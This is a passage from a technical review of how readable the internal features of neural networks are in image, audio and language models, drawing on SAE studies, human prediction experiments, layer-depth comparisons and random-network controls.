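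Two other results of the automated study show that readability depends on much more than whether people can see the inputs. Models that classified images more accurately tended to have less readable units, with a correlation of roughly −0.5. The researchers also tracked one network through training. Its readability score was above chance before training began, apparently because many of its units responded to colour. The score jumped to about 0.93 after one pass through the training images, then fell as the network became more accurate. The researchers suspect that networks first learn simple patterns such as colours and shapes, and later replace them with less recognisable ones.

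The method is also hard to use beyond images because it relies on DreamSim, which learned from people's judgements about which images look alike. Few people could make such judgements about lists of joint angles, so researchers would first need a rendering or some other measure of similarity.

### SAE features in recent vision models

The prediction experiments described so far all examined single units, many of which are polysemantic. Zimmermann and colleagues used an automated score to test whether SAE features are easier to read. They found no systematic difference between two types of SAE and the original units of a vision model, though they describe the test as exploratory.

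Colin and colleagues studied SAE features in six vision transformers, a type of network that divides an image into patches and compares them. Two had learned from images with category labels, and the other four were foundation models, which developers train on broad data for use in many tasks. For each feature, participants saw a synthetic picture, nine photographs that strongly activated it, and heatmaps showing which regions of the photographs mattered. They then either clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph or wrote a short description of the feature. The analysis covers about 13,400 answers from 377 people.

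The score for a click depends on how the chosen spot's activity ranks among all spots in the new photograph. A spot with average activity scores 50 and the most active spot scores 100. Because a few spots often account for most of the activity, a spot with average activity may rank above, say, 70% of the image. In that case, a click on a spot that ranks above 85% would score 75, and random clicks would score 40 on average, not 50. The researchers scored the written descriptions by using a language model to measure how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were.

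| Model | What it learned from | Click score | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labeled images | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | Labeled images | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | Images and captions | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Images and captions | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

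People could locate features in all six models. They did best with ViT-B, a supervised model about the same size as the four foundation models, but the comparison may favour it. The researchers trained the SAEs on images from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 named categories, and tested the features that mattered most for telling those categories apart. Both supervised models had been trained on that same task. The supervised models' advantage could come from features that match common names, which would fit the names view. If so, it is odd that learning from captions gave CLIP and SigLIP no clear advantage over the DINO models.

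Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their performance. They were most confident about DINOv2, the model on which they did worst at the clicking task and agreed with one another least. A researcher who feels certain about a feature after looking at a few examples may also be wrong.

Models whose features were active in small, well-defined regions scored higher on every measure. For click scores, the rank correlation was 0.91, though across only six models. Zimmermann and colleagues had looked for a similar relationship across individual units and found none. Both results may be right, since a property can predict which models are more readable without predicting which units within a model are. Colin and colleagues studied only the last layer of each model, so we can learn little from their results about how readability changes with depth.

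Other researchers are trying to score visual features without asking people each time. Colin and colleagues used CLIP to compare each written description with crops of the images that activated the feature. Average scores ranged from 0.253 to 0.274, compared with about 0.19 for mismatched descriptions and images. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) uses only the example images. It proposes measures of how clear the images' common theme is and whether they contain several distinct themes, along with user studies to compare these measures with human judgement. Both approaches depend on how another network represents the meaning of images. If that network groups images roughly as people do, it may give low scores to a feature that responds to something real but unfamiliar.

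### Why seeing the input isn't always enough

Critics of the view that perception helps people read a model's internals can point out that pictures sometimes mislead, that people overlook some patterns, and that some networks never learned anything general enough to recognise.

Zimmermann and colleagues cite work by Robert Geirhos and others, who showed that feature visualizations can mislead and are not guaranteed to be reliable. For example, suppose a unit responds to dogs in photographs, but a switch elsewhere in the network detects unnatural images and makes the unit respond to flower-like patterns instead. Feature visualization starts from noise, so it triggers the switch and produces a flower. Someone could add such a switch to hide what the unit does.

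Researchers could use photographs instead, which would reveal the dogs and which worked better in Borowski's experiments. But photographs show only how a unit responds to what is in the collection. If the unit also responds to a rare symbol that appears in none of them, researchers will miss it, while a synthetic picture might reveal it.

Image networks also use patterns that people don't notice. In a well-known adversarial attack, researchers added faint noise to a picture of a panda. People saw no difference, but the classifier now identified the animal as a gibbon. Such small changes can add up across an image. For example, a unit might compute a weighted sum of the 150,528 numbers in a 224-by-224-pixel colour image, with each weight either 0.01 or −0.01. If an attacker changes every number by 0.01 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where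 it is negative, the sum rises by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 15. If the attacker chose the directions at random, the sum would typically change by only about 0.04.

Andrew Ilyas and others argued in 2019 that many of these patterns are useful rather than errors. According to Freiesleben's summary of their work, networks learn some patterns that people use and others that people don't, and both kinds help them classify new images correctly. For instance, a fine texture may be a reliable sign of a sweater even though people recognise sweaters by their shape.

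Supporters of the perception view could reply that their view predicts such patterns will be unreadable, because people can't perceive them. That is reasonable, but it changes the claim, because people would now have to be able to perceive the particular pattern and not just see the image. To keep the revised view testable, researchers would have to establish separately which patterns people can perceive, for example by asking them to sort images that contain a pattern from images that don't. Otherwise, saying that people couldn't perceive a pattern would only mean that they failed to read the feature.

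The third objection comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. A program generates the levels, so researchers can choose how many different ones an agent trains on. In 2020, Jacob Hilton and others found that features in the agent's vision network became less readable when the training levels were less varied. They proposed the diversity hypothesis, which says that readable features arise at a given level of abstraction only if the training data are varied enough at that level.

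Memorisation may explain the difference. An agent that practises on a few levels can learn to jump whenever a particular arrangement of blocks and background appears. People can see the whole scene, but it has no general property for them to recognise. With thousands of levels, memorising scenes stops working, and the agent does better by detecting obstacles, which people also notice. Readability changed in this experiment even though the kind of input stayed the same.

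More varied data do not always help. Foundation models generally learn from much larger collections than ImageNet, yet Colin and colleagues found them harder to read than a supervised model of the same size. Zimmermann and colleagues likewise found no overall benefit when they compared models trained on 400 million images with models trained on one million. Adding variety may help mainly when the data have too little of it to prevent memorisation.

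### Perceivable to whom?

These experiments measure what sighted people can read. Colin and colleagues recruited only people who reported no visual impairment. *The Perceptual Gap* (Choudhury, 2026) considers blind people and people with low vision, many of whom use apps that identify objects or describe photographs. Most methods for explaining what an image network did produce another image, such as a heatmap laid over the photograph, which doesn't help someone who can't see the photograph. Choudhury searched four major venues for research on accessibility and human-computer interaction and added papers from elsewhere, but found only ten relevant papers in total.

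A blind person reading an image feature is therefore in much the same position as a sighted person reading a feature of joint angles. Both need a rendering or a description. A description in words is the obvious substitute for seeing the image, because a blind person can read it in braille or listen to it, but Choudhury points out that users often cannot check whether a description is right. For example, touch may confirm that an object is a mug but not that it is blue, and a user may be able to check a description of the background in their own home but not in an unfamiliar street. Choudhury bases this on earlier research and ran no user study.

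Similarly, blind researchers need another person or model to help them check a description of a feature. They can read the feature's recorded activations as numbers and predict from the description what kinds of images should produce high ones, but they need help to find out which images fit the description.

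## Sound: reading features by ear

People can hear the inputs to an audio network, but they take in sound more slowly than pictures. A sighted person can compare nine photographs almost at a glance, while nine two-second clips take 18 seconds to play, and by the end the listener has to remember the first one. If features are easier to read when people can perceive the inputs, people should be able to read features in audio networks, but with more time and effort than in image networks.

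### Waveforms and spectrograms

A microphone measures changes in air pressure thousands of times a second, and the list of measurements is a waveform. Plotted as a line, it shows when a sound is loud, but few people could tell from it which word somebody said. To make a spectrogram, which shows more, a program cuts the waveform into short overlapping windows and calculates how strong each frequency is in each window. In the resulting image, time runs from left to right, frequency runs from bottom to top, and brighter areas mark stronger frequencies. Many audio models take in a mel spectrogram, which spaces the frequencies roughly as human hearing does.

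In *Interpreting and Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Classification of Audio Signals*, Becker, Ackermann and colleagues (2018) gave the same recordings of spoken digits to two networks, one as waveforms of 8,000 numbers and the other as spectrograms of 227 by 227 pixels. The waveform network named the digit correctly 92.5% of the time, and the spectrogram network 95.8%. The researchers then highlighted the parts of each spectrogram that had contributed most to the answer. These parts differed between digits, but the researchers had trouble connecting them to phonemes, the speech sounds that distinguish one word from another.

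People can therefore see a spectrogram without being able to read it, and most find a sound harder to recognise from a picture than by ear. Das and Hitzler (2026), in *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification*, note that listeners recognise properties such as a percussive attack or a bright tone, but can't always infer them from a highlighted spectrogram. According to *Towards Relatable Explainable AI with the Perceptual Process* (2021), people understand sounds by relating them to concepts or to other sounds. Mesaros and Drossos also consider audible explanations more intuitive than visual ones for audio models.

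### Five ways to read an audio feature

In *AudioSAE* (2026), Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues trained SAEs on every encoder layer of two speech models, Whisper and HuBERT. OpenAI's Whisper learned to transcribe speech from 680,000 hours of audio. HuBERT learned from speech without transcripts, by predicting labels for hidden stretches of sound. In the versions the team analysed, each encoder has 12 layers and represents each 20-millisecond frame of sound as 768 numbers. The SAEs expand these into 6,144 features per layer, of which about 50 are active in an average frame. Playing ten two-second clips for each of a model's 73,728 features would take about 410 hours, so listening could only be one of several methods.

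For the listening itself, the researchers inspected the strongest activations in a reference set of 1,000 clips. They also searched for features that match an existing label. If P is the share of clips picked out by a feature that carry the label, and R is the share of labeled clips that the feature picks out, the match is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A feature counted as a match for a type of sound if its F1 score exceeded 0.5. Features matching whispered speech appeared in layers 1 to 5 of HuBERT, and the best one, in layer 4, scored 0.6. A feature would get this score if, for example, it activated on 60% of the whispered clips and 40% of the clips it activated on were not whispered. Features for laughter appeared in layers 1 to 6 of HuBERT and in layers 1, 6 and 9 of Whisper, and features for sighs and sneezes appeared across layers 1 to 7 of both models.

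The search did not reliably find features for animal sounds or breathing. Aparin and colleagues suggest that the models spread these concepts over many features. The labels may also be too broad. A bark sounds little like birdsong, so a network could have a readable feature for each and none for "animal sounds". Another of their methods found a feature for chirping birds.

To connect features to phonemes, the researchers used a program that aligns a recording with its transcript and marks the phoneme in each frame. They labeled a feature with a phoneme if that phoneme occurred in more than half of the frames in which the feature was active. They counted a frame as correct if at least one active feature had the right label. In the last layer, accuracy was 0.92 for Whisper and 0.89 for HuBERT.

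These figures overstate how accurate the features are, because many features are active at once and the test counts a success if any one of them is right. If 20 active features had random labels from a set of 39 phonemes, at least one would be right about 40% of the time. A random-weights control would show how much of the real accuracy comes from this scoring rule. Even so, the features clearly carry a lot of information about phonemes.

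The fourth method turns sound into a picture. For each feature, the researchers cut out one second of spectrogram around every strong activation and averaged these clips. In layer 11 of HuBERT, one average had its energy to the right of the centre, which showed that the feature responds to the beginning of speech. Another had its energy to the left, which showed a feature for the end of speech. Averaging suits these features because the sound always starts or stops at the same point in the window. If a feature responds to a rhythm that can start at any moment, the average may be blurred.

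### When a machine does the listening

The fifth method uses a captioning model, a program that describes sounds in words, instead of a human listener. Aparin and colleagues joined the frames in which a feature was active into two-second clips, captioned the clips with the model, and used GPT-4o mini to combine the captions into one description. They found features their labels had missed, such as ones for ringing alarms, high-pitched beeping and guitar playing.

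Automated captioning worked badly for speech. A feature that activates on the sound "ba" was described as "a man is speaking", which may be true of every clip but also fits countless recordings that don't activate the feature. The captioning model had been trained mainly on music and everyday sounds, not on phonemes. The clips also lacked context because they contained only the frames where the feature was active. When they consisted of many people producing the same isolated vowel, the model could mistake them for a conversation. An English speaker can easily hear "ba", so the problem was the captioning model. Automated interpretability scores could therefore make sound features look much less readable than they are to people.

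Newer models are better at labeling some features. Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders*, studied CosyVoice3, which turns text into speech. Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro labeled one feature as the consonant /k/ and another as the spoken sequence "ing", and both labels picked out new examples perfectly.

CosyVoice3 handles text and speech in the same layers, so researchers can compare the two at the same depth. They measured how often Gemini, given a description of a feature, ranked an example that activates the feature above one that doesn't (the AUROC, for which guessing gives 0.5). In layer 20, the average was 0.921 for features active on text, 0.653 for features active on speech, and 0.558 for features active on both. In the other layers they scored, text features got 0.90 to 0.94 and speech features got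 0.65 to 0.72.

Depth can't explain that gap, but the test favoured text. Gemini was shown the exact active token in a passage of text, but for speech it was given a second of sound, equal to 25 speech tokens, with the relevant one somewhere near the middle. The SAE also reconstructed speech less accurately than text in that layer. Gemini wrote and judged the descriptions, and no people took part, so the result is better evidence of what Gemini can hear than of what people can.

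In *AR&D*, Faisal, Huy and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Qwen2-Audio, a language model that accepts sound, and used captions to name the features. Expert listeners rated 50 of the names at an average of 4.29 out of 5, compared with 2.13 for names that the same procedure produced for the model's original units. However, the researchers had kept only the features for which the clips that activated them most strongly were most alike, and the listeners, like the raters in Network Dissection, didn't have to predict anything.

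Faisal and colleagues also explain that choosing examples is harder for sound than for images, because one audio token may be too short to contain a recognisable sound, while neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object. They therefore ranked clips by a feature's average activity multiplied by the share of tokens on which it was active. When they used average activity alone, the F1 score for the match between the generated names and human labels fell from 0.60 to 0.42.

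Das and Hitzler use calculated tags instead of captions. They measure 57 properties of each three-second music clip, such as tempo and loudness, and tag high and low values. For example, a clip in the top quarter for average frequency is tagged "bright", and one in the bottom quarter "dark". A program then searches for combinations of tags, such as "soft and melodic", that match a unit's activity. This worked for several units in networks that classify genres and instruments. But these networks take in the 57 properties instead of the sound itself, and the tags only approximate what people hear.

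### Why it takes 1,152 features to erase an "A"

A readable description of one feature may cover only a small part of how a network represents a sound. Aparin and colleagues tested this with recordings of five people saying the letters of the alphabet. They ranked HuBERT's features by how well they distinguished "A" from the other vowels, then removed them one at a time, retraining a classifier to recognise the letter after each removal. They had to remove 1,152 of the 6,144 features, or about 19%, to erase "A" almost completely. The other vowels remained recognisable until they had removed more than 27%, so at least some features were specific to "A".

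According to the researchers, erasing a speech concept takes hundreds or thousands of features, while tens can be enough for a concept such as gender or occupation in a text model. The number for speech depends heavily on the classifier. With a standard penalty on large weights (regularisation), removing 160 to 400 features was enough. The researchers have more trust in the higher estimate from the classifier without this penalty, since the penalty may cause a classifier to miss information that is still there. But the classifier without the penalty had more features than training examples, which made its results unstable. The text experiments used other models and concepts, so the size of the gap between speech and text is uncertain.

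Recognising a vowel, by contrast, took only one or two features. Both results are possible because the network stores the same information many times. Suppose 300 features respond to "A", each for a different combination of voice, pitch and moment within the vowel. A listener might describe any of them correctly, and one might be enough to detect the vowel, but erasing the vowel would mean finding all 300. The experiment is evidence against the idea that each sound has a single feature, but it doesn't show that the individual features are unreadable.

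Researchers can also change what Whisper does without describing its features. Whisper sometimes produces words when given only noise. Aparin and colleagues trained a classifier to find the 100 features that best predicted this error, then shifted their activity. The share of noise clips that Whisper treated as speech fell from 37% to 11%, while Whisper's word error rate on real speech rose from 5.1% to 5.5%. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, used a broader definition of the error and reported a drop from 72.6% to 14.1% in the small version of Whisper.

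These results come from models on which SAEs work fairly well. Aparin and colleagues also tried EnCodec, a network that compresses audio, but left it out because its features were not sparse enough. *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* (Paek, Zang and colleagues, 2025) did use EnCodec, with SAEs that left 55% to 95% of features inactive. Even at 95%, an SAE with 16,384 features has about 800 active at once, far too many for a person to go through by ear. Paek and colleagues instead trained classifiers to predict pitch, loudness and tone colour from the features. Across the three types of audio model they studied, the classifiers identified the correct pitch, out of 66 options, 75% to 87% of the time, but were much less accurate for tone colour.

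### Which layers hold which properties of speech

Most studies of depth in speech models use probes. Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*, trained probes on all 12 main layers of HuBERT and of wav2vec 2.0, a similar model. They found each property most clearly in the following layers:

| Property | HuBERT | wav2vec 2.0 |
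|---|---|---|
| Pitch in hertz | 1 | 1 |
| Boundaries between phonemes | 4 | 1 |
| Pitch relative to the speaker's usual range | 7 | 5 |
| Which syllable has the stress | 7 | 8 |
| Which phoneme it is | 9 | 8 |

The properties closest to the raw sound are clearest in early layers, as the distance view suggests. Phonemes, which are categories named by linguists, are clearest in later layers, which fits the names view. For detecting phoneme boundaries, the layer hardly matters, since all 12 scored between 0.73 and 0.79. Probes already scored 0.65 to 0.68 on boundaries when the models had barely begun training, so much of that score takes almost no training. Scores for identifying phonemes rose from 0.18 to about 0.8 during training.

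HuBERT's training also shows that the layer where phonemes are clearest depends on more than distance. In the first stage, the model predicts labels based on simple acoustic measurements. In the second, a new model, trained from scratch, predicts labels taken from the first model's sixth layer. After the same number of training steps, phonemes were clearest in layer 5 of the first model and layer 9 of the second. Both models have the same design and input, so the different training targets probably caused the shift.

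Other studies find different patterns. *Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information* (2025) reports that in several versions of wav2vec 2.0, phonemes and tones are clearest in the middle layers and the speaker's identity in the early ones. But in the 32-layer encoder of a larger Whisper model, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Transcription*, detected accent best in layer 22, the speaker's gender in layer 25 and background noise in layer 27. They averaged activity over each whole recording, which may favour deep layers that have already combined information from different moments. The last layers can also behave unusually. In *InsideSSL*, Sadok and Alameda-Pineda (2026) found that activity becomes much less varied around layer 11 in wav2vec 2.0, but not in HuBERT.

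A probe can combine hundreds of units, so its success doesn't mean anyone could read a single feature. The evidence on SAE features is thinner. Faisal and colleagues found that the names they generated for features matched human labels better in later layers, with scores of 0.49, 0.55 and 0.60 in layers 5, 16 and 26. But these layers belong to the language model inside Qwen2-Audio, which receives the sound only after a 32-layer encoder has processed it.

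Features in early layers may also be less stable. When Aparin and colleagues trained a second SAE on HuBERT from a different random start, only 419 of the 6,144 features in layer 1 had a close match, compared with 4,295 in layer 10. So a layer can be close to the input and still not give researchers a fixed set of features to read.

### Sounds outside human hearing

People hear frequencies from about 20 to 20,000 hertz (cycles per second). Many bats call above that range, and elephants produce rumbles that are partly below it. A network can process such recordings as easily as speech, but a person who wants to hear what activates a feature needs a rendering. Suppose that a bat's call falls from 60,000 to 45,000 hertz in 5 milliseconds. A researcher could make it audible in several ways:

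| Rendering | Result | What it distorts |
|---|---|---|
| Play it ten times slower | 6,000 to 4,500 hertz in 50 milliseconds | Duration and rhythm |
| Subtract 43,000 hertz from every frequency | 17,000 to 2,000 hertz in 5 milliseconds | Ratios between frequencies, which people hear as musical intervals |
| Divide every frequency by ten but keep the duration | 6,000 to 4,500 hertz in 5 milliseconds | Fine detail, since about 26 waves replace 262 |

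Each choice could lead listeners to describe the same feature differently. After the subtraction, a fall in pitch of less than half an octave sounds like a fall of more than three octaves. In the slowed version, calls that were a tenth of a second apart are heard a second apart, so a listener might not notice that the feature responds to rapid repetition.

The network still needs the original recording. Becker and colleagues stretched or compressed the frequencies in their spectrograms to give male voices roughly the pitch of female ones, and vice versa. A network trained to identify the speaker's gender then gave the opposite answer about 80% of the time. Researchers who base a description on shifted sound therefore have to convert it back to the original frequencies before testing it.

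Researchers can also turn data that isn't audio into sound, which Mesaros and Drossos consider promising for explaining AI systems. *Singing Materials* (2026) did this with the vibrations of atoms in crystals. Listeners rated two of the renderings 4 out of 5 for comfort and a third, which produced harsh whistling tones, 2.5. There was a trade-off between comfort and accuracy in a listening task about differences in mass, so the most comfortable rendering may not be the most informative.

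## Text: does readability fall with distance from the input?

Language models provide the best test of the distance view. People can read all of the input, and researchers have trained SAEs on every layer of several models, so they can compare layers while the kind of input stays the same. If the view is right, features should become steadily harder to describe from the first layer to the last.

In 2023, OpenAI published GPT-4's descriptions of individual units and reported that the method worked poorly on larger models, "possibly because later layers are harder to explain". This was a guess, and the method's limits could also explain the result. GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did, and many of the units may have been polysemantic. Newer studies use SAE features and more capable models to describe them, but give conflicting results about which layers are easiest to read.

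### Four measurements

The clearest decline is in Pythia-160M, an open model with 12 layers. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied its attention layers, which carry information from one token to another. They trained SAEs on the output of these layers, and also built a replacement for each layer out of about 6,000 simple units. They then gave 100 SAE features and 100 of the new units per layer an automated interpretability score. Both sets of scores fell in deeper layers. The researchers suggest that later features may be more polysemantic, or that the scoring method may miss features that depend on words much earlier in the text, in which case readable features could score low.

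Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025), in *CE-Bench*, got the best results from middle layers, using a score that involves no descriptions at all. GPT-4.1 wrote 5,000 pairs of stories about 1,000 subjects, and each pair portrays its subject in opposite ways. One story about a computer describes a machine that never falters, and the other a device that can't add two numbers. The researchers average each feature's activity over all the tokens in a story, which gives a list of averages for each story, V₁ and V₂. They then calculate

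C = |V₁ − V₂|

D = |(V₁ + V₂) − I|

where I is the average of V₁ + V₂ over all pairs. The score is the largest entry in C plus the largest entry in D, minus a penalty that depends on the SAE's sparsity. Of the six layers they tested in the 26-layer model Gemma-2-2B, layers 10 and 15 scored highest.

Because the score uses only the largest entries, it depends on one or two features out of about 16,000. The averaging also gives more weight to features that stay active throughout a story. A feature with an activity of 10 on one token in a hundred and zero on the rest averages 0.1, while a feature with a steady activity of 1 averages 1. CE-Bench therefore gives higher scores to layers that contain a strong feature for a story's theme, even if the typical feature in those layers is hard to describe.

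He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *SAEExplainer* that the effect of depth depended on the test. They trained a language model to turn a feature's direction directly into a sentence describing it, and tested these descriptions at five depths in Gemma-2-9B, from 10% to 90% of the way through the model. They used Gur-Arieh and colleagues' input and output tests, plus one in which another language model uses the description to write text that should activate the feature. All three scores peaked at 30% depth and dipped at 50%. At 70% and 90% depth, the input score was stable and back above 80%, while the output score kept falling and was lowest at 90%.

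These results depend on the descriptions as well as the features. For the same features in one layer of Gemma-2-9B, the score on the writing test was 21% with the default descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public database of features. It was 39% with GPT-5's descriptions and 46% with the trained explainer's.

Liu and colleagues let an agent test and revise its own descriptions for up to ten rounds, on 50 features from each of five layers of Gemma-2-2B. They used three scores:

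- The input score combines the share of fitting prompts that activate the feature with the share of near misses that leave it inactive.
- The output score measures how well a second description covers the tokens that become more likely when the researchers strengthen the feature, with a deduction for tokens that become less likely.
- The functional score is a language model's rating, from 1 to 5, of a statement that links the feature's input to its output. When two researchers rated 40 of these statements themselves, their ratings had correlations of about 0.8 with the model's.

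| Layer | Input score, first description | Input score, after revision | Output score, after revision | Functional score, after revision | Features that passed all three tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93% | 96% | 68% | 3.94 | 84% |
| 6 | 82% | 94% | 71% | 3.86 | 74% |
| 12 | 82% | 92% | 66% | 3.92 | 74% |
| 18 | 80% | 91% | 72% | 3.94 | 78% |
| 24 | 79% | 94% | 70% | 4.28 | 90% |

The first descriptions partly fit the view that readability falls with distance from the input. Their input score falls from 93% to 79%, but most of the drop comes before layer 6. After revision, the scores at layer 0 and layer 24 differ by only two points. First descriptions are less reliable for deeper features, but further testing removes most of the difference.

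The functional score is highest at layer 24, the deepest layer tested. One feature there responds to construction materials and promotes words such as "mortar" and "limestone". A feature in layer 0 responds to the word "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst", and the researchers found no evidence that the two are connected. The 25 layers after layer 0 can change what that feature does, while only one layer comes after layer 24.

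Gulko and colleagues and Liu and colleagues studied the same model, with SAEs from the same published collection, so their disagreement about the middle layers probably comes from measuring different things. Scores from different studies also can't be compared directly. For a single layer of Pythia-160M, van der Ben and colleagues found that the average score for predicting a feature's activity token by token ranged from 0.57 to 0.71, depending on the text dataset they used.

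### Tokens at one end, predictions at the other

Some features in early layers are easy to describe because they respond to a single word. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched for such features among 3.9 million SAE features from six language models. A feature qualified if its second-strongest activation was at least 30% below its strongest and one whole word accounted for at least 12 of its top 20 activations. In GPT-2 Small, 91% of the features that qualified were in layer 0. Automatic descriptions contained that word for 64% of them, compared with 8% of other features.

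By this strict definition, single-token features are rare even in layer 0 of GPT-2 Small, where they make up about 330 of the 24,576 features. The loosest criteria the researchers tried gave about 20 times as many across the model. Only one or two features met the strict criteria in layer 0 of Gemma-2-9B, so the pattern may not carry over to larger models. The type of SAE also matters. Cho and colleagues found 46 times as many single-token features in Gemma-2-9B as in the similarly sized Llama-3.1-8B, whose SAEs came from a different collection. Researchers need SAEs of the same type at every layer to compare depths fairly.

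The change after layer 0 is abrupt. In GPT-2 Small, 87% of layer 0 features had no close match in layer 1, but only 16% of layer 1 features had no close match in layer 2. Gemma-2-2B showed a similar break, with 83% unmatched at the first step, 52% at the second and less than 5% in later layers. This fits the early drop in Liu and colleagues' input scores. In these models the first step or two matter far more than the rest, whereas under the distance view each added layer makes features harder to describe.

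After that, more features depend on combinations of words. Liu and colleagues tested one feature from layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B on each of the 255,994 ordinary tokens in the vocabulary. No token activated it alone, but 39 did when "Despite" came before them, including "soundness" and "flawless". A researcher who tested only single tokens would have concluded that the feature never activates.

Other features depend on words much further back. One of the attention units that He, Wang and colleagues found in Pythia-160M helps the model predict "you" after a word that "you" has already followed in the same text. If a letter contains "thank you", the unit can become active when "thank" appears again. If a describer sees only a window of 21 tokens, as in SAEBench, and the earlier "thank you" was 50 tokens back, the describer sees an ordinary "thank" and nothing to explain why the unit is active on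 this one and not on others. A longer window might make the unit easy to describe.

Near the output, researchers can read a layer in terms of the words it makes more likely. The logit lens, which comes from a 2020 blog post, applies the model's last step to the activity of an earlier layer, much as Gur-Arieh and colleagues apply it to a single feature's direction. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the formula:

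token scores at layer ℓ = W · LN(h)

Here h is the activity at layer ℓ, W is the unembedding matrix (the grid of weights that produces the token scores), and LN is the rescaling that the model normally applies just before multiplying by W. The result is a ranked list of words that anyone who knows the language can read.

The list is only an approximation. *PatchLens* (2026) warns that later layers may overwrite a word that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model uses may never reach the top of the list. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, uses the method only on the last ten layers because it is less reliable far from the output. According to *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), the method often fails in middle layers, and a variant called the tuned lens adds a learned correction for each layer.

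People can read both a language model's input and its output, and the middle layers are far from both. This could explain why Liu and colleagues' features passed all three tests least often at layers 6 and 12, and why He, Zhao and colleagues saw a dip halfway through Gemma-2-9B. If so, readability depends on distance from the output as well as from the input.

SAEExplainer's output scores were lowest near the output, which seems to contradict this but may result from how the system was trained to describe features. It writes one description per feature. It was trained first on Neuronpedia's descriptions, then rewarded for descriptions whose example texts activated the feature. The second stage didn't reward it for describing the feature's effect on the output, which often differs from what activates the feature. Liu and colleagues wrote separate descriptions of what activates a feature and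 how it affects the output. Even before revision, their output score was highest at layer 24, at 47%, compared with 23% to 34% in the other layers.

### Networks that have learned nothing

A good description of an early feature may reveal more about the text than about the network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this with random-weights controls on five Pythia models, with 70 million, 160 million, 410 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training sets). They compared five versions of each:

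1. The trained model.
2. A model in which they had replaced all weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones.
3. The same, except that it kept the trained vectors for input tokens and the trained unembedding matrix.
4. The model as it was before training began.
5. A noise control, which was the trained model with a fresh random vector in place of each input token. The word "dog" got a different vector every time it appeared, so no feature could respond to it consistently.

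The researchers trained a separate SAE for each layer they studied in every version. Each SAE had 64 features for each number in the layer's activations, with 32 features active at a time. They drew 100 features at random from each SAE. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters wrote descriptions of these features and scored them by fuzzing, which tests whether the model can tell from a description if the right tokens in a passage are marked.

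In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while those for the noise control were close to chance. The trained network's advantage was clearer in the smallest model. Scores fell with depth in the three smallest models, whether trained or random, but showed no overall fall in the model with 1 billion parameters. The decline in the random networks casts doubt on the idea that scores fall in Pythia-160M because later layers contain more sophisticated concepts. A random network has learned no concepts, so its decline must have another cause, such as the gradual mixing of each token with its neighbours.

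Van der Ben and colleagues later found that fuzzing was unreliable in every comparison they made, even when they only reworded the descriptions. This is a serious problem for ranking individual features, but less serious for Heap and colleagues' comparison, which averages over many features. Heap and colleagues also repeated the comparison with detection, a yes-or-no test on whole passages that van der Ben and colleagues found more stable, and again got similar results for trained and random networks.

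Random networks can produce readable features because they don't destroy all the structure in their input. Suppose that a token's vector is x = Dz, where z is a long list with only a few entries that aren't zero. If a random layer multiplies x by a grid of weights R, the result is

Rx = (RD)z

Only the directions that carry the list z change, so an SAE may still be able to find z. A real layer also contains nonlinear functions. In small simulations, Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks can make this sparse structure more pronounced. They leave open whether preserving or amplifying the structure matters more in language models.

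The example features are easy to mistake for learned concepts. In layer 24 of a random version of the largest model, one feature was active on the token "tasks" in all three of its strongest examples. The describer summed it up as nouns that mostly refer to tasks, responsibilities or jobs, which could suggest that the network had a concept of work. Another feature, in layer 20 of a version with random token vectors, was active on "Stark" in the names of a town, a lighting company and a film character. To check whether a feature like the first represents a concept or a word, a researcher could replace "tasks" with "duties" and see whether the feature stays active.

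### Counting how many tokens a feature responds to

Heap and colleagues measured this difference with token entropy. They take the examples that activate a feature most strongly and add up its activity on each token. If pᵢ is the share of the total that falls on token i, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Suppose that 97% of one feature's activity falls on "tasks" and 3% on "task". Its entropy is

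−(0.97 × log₂ 0.97) − (0.03 × log₂ 0.03) ≈ 0.04 + 0.15 = 0.19 bits

If another feature's activity is spread evenly over 16 tokens, each token has a share of 1/16, and the entropy is 16 × (1/16) × 4 = 4 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of tokens, which is about 1.1 for the first feature and 16 for the second.

| Version | Description scores in the largest model | Token entropy |
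|---|---|---|
| Trained | High | Rises with depth |
| Random or untrained | Similar to the trained model | Generally lower, without the rise |
| Noise control | Close to chance | High in every layer |

Only the trained networks combined good scores with an entropy that rose from layer to layer. High entropy suggests an abstract concept only when the score is also good, because the noise control had high entropy too. A feature that responds to 16 unrelated tokens has the same entropy, 4 bits, as one that responds to 16 words for family members. In the random networks, features that responded to more tokens generally had worse descriptions. This link was weaker in the trained network, where some features responded to many tokens and still had descriptions that predicted them well.

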